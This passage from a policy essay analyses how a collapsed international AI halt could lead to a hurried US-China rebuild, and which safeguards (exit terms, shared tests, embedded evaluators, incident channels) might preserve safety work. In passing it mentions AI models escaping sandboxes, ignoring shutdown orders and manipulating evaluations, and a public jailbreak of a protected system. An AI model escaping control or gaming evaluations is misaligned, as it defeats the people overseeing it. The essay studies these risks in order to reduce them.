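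A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Its aim is more modest, which is to combine the Department of Energy's supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research. The AI companies that are partners in the mission remain separate competitors. In a rebuild, however, the government could use the department's secure laboratories and existing contracts to set up a central project quickly.

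Such a project would have advantages for safety. It would end the race among American companies, and it could afford enough chips and staff to run many checks in parallel. National laboratories also have long experience guarding secrets and handling dangerous materials.

A rebuild would probably lose most independent oversight. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warns in *Pacing the Frontier* that rules covering only public models may push the strongest capabilities into private systems that few people can examine. A secret state model would be an extreme case of this.

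In the same set of comments, Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, says he thinks American companies could coordinate fairly easily but is much more worried about an arms race with China. He writes that the Manhattan Project's scientists thought they might ignite the atmosphere but tested the bomb anyway, and he fears that governments would take similar risks with AI.

This is a little unfair to the physicists, whose calculations before the test had indicated that ignition would not occur. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for whether a new AI model will stay under control.

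Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the usual assumptions behind a race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive, and argue that these are reasons not to start one. Under these assumptions, a country that is about to lose has reason to attack before its rival finishes. The winner might also lose control of such a powerful system. If its government kept control, that government could become strong enough to ignore courts and voters. Katzke and Futerman therefore see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer restraint if it could rely on the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on their work, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

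The political scientist James Fearon doubts that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even very advanced AI would not let a country safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could not rehearse a perfect first strike in the real world, and the defender could use decoys or other ways to deliver its weapons. If he is right, finishing second would be damaging but survivable, and a government could risk waiting for a test result. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A government that wrongly expected total defeat would still be tempted to skip the test.

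The belief that a rival is building the technology would be more dangerous after a failed agreement than in the first race, because governments would have spent years telling their citizens that it was too dangerous for anyone to build.

### How many weeks the precautions would take

A government's temptation to skip safety work should depend on how much time it would save. Suppose a country needs 26 weeks to rebuild a frontier model without precautions. It then adds these, at roughly the lengths that AI companies used in 2025 and 2026:

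| Precaution | Added weeks |
|---|---|
| Hardening the training environment | 2 |
| Waiting before the model may work on AI research | 2 |
| Outside testing | 4 |
| Monitoring, at 20% extra computing for half of the work | 2.6 |
| Total | 10.6 |

The monitoring figure is 26 × 0.5 × 0.2. If the steps are done one after another, no test fails, and the country can't get more chips, the rebuild takes 36.6 weeks, about 41% longer than 26 weeks.

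If the rival skips every precaution, the careful country gives up 10.6 weeks. That changes who finishes first only when the two are less than 10.6 weeks apart. If the careful country is further ahead than that, it still wins, and if it is further behind, it would lose even if it skipped every precaution too.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months (about 30 weeks) since 2023. The gap has ranged from four months (about 17 weeks) to 14 months. The next table shows how many weeks of lead would remain if the leader took precautions and the follower took none.

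| Assumption | Cost of precautions | Left of a 7-month lead | Left of a 4-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10.6 | 20 | 7 |
| Hardening done during the halt, and the wait overlaps with testing | 6.6 | 24 | 11 |
| Two months of outside testing, then two months of repairs | 24 | 6 | none, and the rival wins by 7 |

The last row is plausible, because testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities late and AISI's repairs took a long time in 2026. A failed test would therefore put far more pressure on a government than the planned precautions would.

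The seven-month figure may also be out of date, since its data end in December 2025. In 2026 the best models with openly published weights, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Stanford HAI reports that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has "closed almost completely." That gap is in performance, and a small difference in scores can still take months to make up. None of these comparisons includes models that developers keep secret.

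More importantly, the lead would probably be smaller after a halt than before it, because both countries would have spent years under the same limits, giving the follower time to catch up. Carlsmith adds that inspectors could hardly judge whether a new model was safe without seeing technical secrets, some of which would leak. If the lead shrank from seven months to two (about 9 weeks), a leader that took the 10.6 weeks of precautions would lose the race.

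An advantage in chips could widen the gap again. If the leader had 50% more chips than its rival, and the speed of the work depended only on chips, the rival would need 39 weeks to do what the leader did in 26. That 13-week gap would be just long enough for the precautions.

Precautions would lengthen a fast rebuild proportionally more than a slow one. If the basic work took 13 weeks, the precautions would add 9.3 weeks, or more than 70%. If it took a year, they would add about 13 weeks, or a quarter.

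Governments would also have to decide without knowing how far apart they were. Suppose the leader thinks its rival could be anywhere from zero to seven months behind, with every gap equally likely. If the leader spends 10.6 weeks taking every precaution and the rival takes none, the leader has about a 35% chance of losing the race. A government that expected defeat to be fatal might find that risk unacceptable, even though it would probably still win.

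### A short halt or a long one

Some of these dangers would depend little on how long the halt lasted. An agreement that collapsed after six months could leave as much mistrust as one that collapsed after six years, and a state program could be secret in either case. The precautions would take about the same number of weeks either way.

Overhang, the loss of staff and the value of research all depend heavily on how long the restraint lasts. After a few months, most of the old teams could return and the jump in capabilities would be small, but researchers would have learned little. Carlsmith expects the first few years to be the most valuable for alignment, because researchers would make the easiest discoveries first. He also thinks a large coalition could enforce limits on computing for at least that long. After a decade, alignment research would probably progress more slowly, while chips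 would have kept getting cheaper, methods would have kept improving, and many experienced people would have left.

The kinds of research the agreement allowed could matter as much as how long it lasted. If researchers could use existing models for alignment work under supervision, and inspectors kept new training methods from spreading, a three-year halt might lead to a rebuild safer than the race it had interrupted. But under a ban on nearly all research, honest researchers would stop, including those working on alignment, while a secret state team could keep improving its methods with a few hidden chips. After the collapse, that team could make a large jump in capability while relying on safety methods that were several years old.

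## Measures that would keep safety work in a hurried rebuild

A government that has just caught its rival cheating is unlikely to design safety tests with it. Negotiators would therefore have to settle most protections for safety work while the agreement was still in force, starting with how its limits would end.

### Exit terms

Finke found no treaty that could serve as a model for ending AI limits in an orderly way, so he proposes a two-stage design. The limits would apply for five years while the members set up an organization to propose the conditions under which developers could safely go further. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. As developers met the conditions, the ceiling on training would rise in steps. Finke takes the idea from the 1985 ozone convention, whose members committed to research first and chose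 binding measures later. Because AI develops much faster, he would impose the limits at once and leave only the conditions for later.

Raising the ceiling on training compute in steps would slow the rebuild. Suppose the ceiling rose from 10^24 to 10^26 operations, at most tripling each time, with four weeks of outside testing before each further rise. That would take five rises and four rounds of testing, adding 16 weeks to the training time. But both sides would wait, so neither would fall behind the other.

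The plan is weakest at the end of the fifth year. If the members can't agree on conditions, they either extend the limits for two years or let them end. A country that wanted an unconditional restart would only have to keep disagreeing. Finke also points out that developers who expect the limits to lapse can prepare for that date. Negotiators could instead keep the limits in place until everyone accepts the conditions, but fewer governments would sign.

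A member could also withdraw on its own after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips for a frontier training run and is starting to build a data center. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so members that gave notice at once would be free to train by the time the data center opened. If no outsider could catch up, he would omit the clause.

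Four months is fairly short. In a set of 86 international agreements that Finke cites, roughly 70% had longer notice periods. Arms treaties vary widely:

| Treaty | Notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits ended in 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
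| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 3 months | No member has left |
| New START, 2010 | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023 without formally leaving |

(Finke lists six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X says three.)

A notice period keeps inspectors in place a little longer and gives diplomats time to change a government's mind. North Korea first gave notice that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, then suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. But countries also use the time to get ready. Japan's navy spent the two years before Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty designing the heaviest battleships ever built. In 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of leaving a treaty on medium-range missiles, and 16 days after the treaty ended it tested a type of missile the treaty had banned.

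In an AI rebuild, some of that preparation could be safety work. For example, engineers could harden the training environment during the notice period, though outside testing would have to wait for a finished model. Notice helps only if a country respects it. In 2003 North Korea counted the days of notice it had already used in 1993 and declared itself out one day later.

### Safety research during the halt

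If researchers keep working on alignment and evaluation during the halt, the rebuild starts with better methods and with people who know how to use them. But the same work can make models more capable. In 2026, for example, OpenAI trained a model to remember its instructions over long sessions, which made it safer and probably also more capable.

Scher and colleagues want a narrow ban on research that advances AI toward superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. The second category matters because advances in distributed training, which lets many small data centers act as one, are among the main difficulties for inspectors, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Alignment researchers could still study existing models and, with approval, train mid-sized ones.

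This rule is easy to apply to some projects. For example, measuring how much a model's behavior changes when it detects a test requires no new training method. Other projects, like the one on long sessions, fall on both sides of the line. A regulator who judged them by purpose might approve an experiment from one team and forbid the same experiment from another.

The members could also control where such research is done. Scher and Thiergart describe a mutually trusted data center, which all parties consider secure enough not to leak what runs inside it. They propose it for checking declared training runs, but it could also host the riskier alignment experiments. Nobody has built one yet, and running research there would keep useful safety results from other developers.

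Keeping safety staff active requires money for salaries and chips, and governments tire of paying for readiness, as the United States did with Safeguard C. The staff would at least have real work to do on the AI models already in use. Finke cites a database that lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them caused by malicious people. Even so, a government in a hurry might reassign its best testers to capability work in the first week of a rebuild. Giving the safety staff a separate budget and chain of command would make that harder but not impossible.

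### Tests that outlast the agreement

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, who once chaired the risk group of the international body against money laundering, argues that rivals should negotiate when to slow down instead of how fast to go. She lists possible warning signs, including AI doing much more AI research by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, and unusual jumps in computing. If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, each side would slow or pause specified work. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also calls for a way to define urgent safety concerns.

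The minimum safety work in a rebuild might be a containment test, a shutdown drill and a measurement of how much the model speeds up AI research. The standard should be precise and public before anyone knows the results, like the FDA's two-month rule for vaccines, so that officials have less room to reinterpret it.

Passing a fixed test can create false confidence, though. Finke describes a test in which testers had strong incentives to extract harmful answers from a protected AI system. In 3,000 hours, none of them got it to answer all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

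Negotiators could keep the tests binding after a country withdraws, either by writing a clause that survives withdrawal or by putting the tests in a separate agreement. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country that leaves a treaty is free of its obligations unless the treaty provides otherwise. A separate agreement has worked at least once. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep announcing ballistic missile launches, as a separate 1988 agreement required.

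Sellers can also attach conditions to what they export. In 2009 the UN Security Council urged exporters of nuclear material to require that inspections of the material continue even if the buyer ended its agreement with the inspectors. A country that sells AI chips could set a similar condition, but this would have little effect on a buyer that makes its own chips.

The two sides would also need to trust each other's test results. According to Scher and Thiergart, each side would have to be sure that the tested model is the one in use, that the test doesn't leak either side's secrets, and that it measures what it should. Some chips already have a sealed area that could run only code approved by both sides, without showing either side the other's data. Scher and Thiergart warn that these chips may not withstand a determined government, and that most of the verification methods they examine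 need years of development. Physical inspection can replace many of these methods, but a country that leaves the agreement may send the inspectors home. The verification equipment would therefore have to be ready before the agreement failed.

### Evaluators who stay

Evaluators embedded in AI companies could notice within days if a company dropped a test. Amodei proposes a national law requiring companies to admit them. This would help in a rebuild because the law would stay in force after the country left a treaty, so evaluators would keep their right of access.

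The law would work only to the extent that the government was willing to apply it to its own projects. A legislature could exempt secret military projects, and the evaluators might answer to the officials who set the deadline. Evaluators also see much of a project's work, as the Soviet spy George Koval did in his safety job at Oak Ridge, so a government would want to vet them and might admit very few.

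Wagman adds that evaluators inside an American company can't tell Beijing whether another American company is continuing in secret. Foreign evaluators could, but they would probably be the first to be removed after a collapse. Interviews and protected whistleblowers might fill part of the gap. Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective, though a whistleblower in a secret wartime-style program would take an enormous risk.

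### An incident channel between rivals

If a model escapes, the country that built it knows best how to recognize and stop it. Its officials could phone the other side to tell them which systems to disconnect and that the intrusion is not an attack. A government that has openly left an agreement has less reason to keep quiet than the officials in Sverdlovsk, who had a violation to hide.

This measure is the closest to existing. When the United States and China agreed on their AI incident channel in September 2026, they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. Before President Trump's November trip to China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed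 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The channel would cost almost nothing compared with the other measures. It could fail if the wrong people staffed it. At the two countries' 2024 talks on AI in Geneva, the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch that Brookings criticizes. It could also fail if nobody answered. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government might also keep quiet about an escape because a warning would show its rival what the model can do.

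If both sides had regularly exchanged reports of minor incidents for years, a call about a major incident would seem less like a confession or a trick.

### Why a country that has left would still comply

Finke assumes that great powers would keep an AI agreement mainly to protect their reputation, which is worth more if countries with advanced AI and countries without it still gain from trading with each other. A country that has already left the agreement has lost much of that reputation, so it would need other reasons to keep testing its systems for safety.

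A crash program's strongest reason to keep safety work is that its own model could harm it. A model that ignores orders or escapes its sandbox endangers the government's networks first, so even a ruthless program has reason to test containment and shutdown. These tests can also be quick. The same motive is much weaker for testing whether a model helps strangers make biological weapons, because a secret model has few users. It is weakest for slow tests that would lead to months of repairs if the model failed.

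Fear of retaliation is a second reason to prevent incidents, and also a reason to report them. If an escaped Chinese model shut down American hospitals, Washington might retaliate before finding out whether anyone had ordered the attack.

The third reason is reciprocity. As in the 2013 race model, it works only if each country can check on the other. Otherwise, each has to assume the other is skipping the tests.

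Some rules may survive because following them requires little sacrifice. Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect this, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Commanders generally want to make such decisions themselves, at least for now. A rule that delayed a new model by ten weeks would test that goodwill much more.

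### Sharing safety methods with a rival

Helping an enemy with safety has a precedent. In 1962 a Pentagon official publicly described the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of American nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. Unlike these locks, which don't make a bomb more powerful, many AI safety methods make a model more useful, so sharing them could help the rival go faster.

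The 2013 race model also gives a leader a reason to keep a method secret. Take a lead (Δ) of 0.1 and enmity (e) of 0.8, for which the leader chose a safety level (s) of 0.125. Now suppose a new method halves the time that safety costs. If both countries have it, the leader's safety level rises to 0.25. If only the leader has it, the follower has to give up more of its own safety to overtake, and the indifference calculation becomes

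s/2 − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/(e − 0.5), or about 0.33.

On these numbers, sharing the method is better than having no method, but keeping it secret is better still. However, the leader in this model always wins, so the follower's precautions never matter. If the follower might win by luck, or might use a dangerous model before the race is over, the leader has a good case for sharing the method.

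A country can share a description of how a model escaped, or a procedure for testing a shutdown system, without giving away much that would speed up training. Sharing a training method that makes models follow instructions more reliably would give away much more. Amodei supports coordination with China on safety but would keep the export controls on chips. Those controls would limit how far a shared method could speed China up, but they might also make Beijing suspect that American safety advice was another way to slow it down.

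### Would preparing for a restart make one more likely?

All of these measures rest on the idea that governments can plan for collapse. An exit clause sets out how to leave the agreement, a standing team of experts makes leaving easier, and a president might conclude from agreed tests that a rebuild would be safe enough. Rivals may also misread the preparations, as the Americans feared Moscow would in 1961, because they would struggle to distinguish a team practicing safe training from one about to start training for real.

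There is some historical support for both sides. The Soviet Union seems to have stayed ready to test during the moratorium, and it was the country that broke it. But the United States never used the standby force it kept under Safeguard C. The promise of that force won the Joint Chiefs' support for the test ban, so preparation helped bring about the restraint. Stafford and Trager's model also includes pacts that last only because both parties could race again.

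The disagreement depends on whether preparation reduces the danger of a rebuild enough to offset a higher chance of collapse. Suppose an agreement has a 30% chance of collapsing, and a rebuild would then have a 20% chance of ending in disaster, for an overall risk of 6%. If preparation raises the chance of collapse to 40% but halves the danger of the rebuild, the overall risk falls to 4%. If the chance of collapse rises to 40% but the danger of the rebuild falls only to 17%, the overall risk rises to 6.8%.

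Governments should be selective about what they prepare. An incident channel or an agreed shutdown test makes a rebuild safer without making it much faster, and probably does little to tempt anyone to leave the agreement. Standing research teams also improve safety, but they are harder to justify because they shorten a rebuild. Governments could reduce the suspicion, if not the temptation, by having American and Chinese testers work together. If both countries' staff practice shutting down a model in the same data center, neither government has to guess what the other is preparing there.
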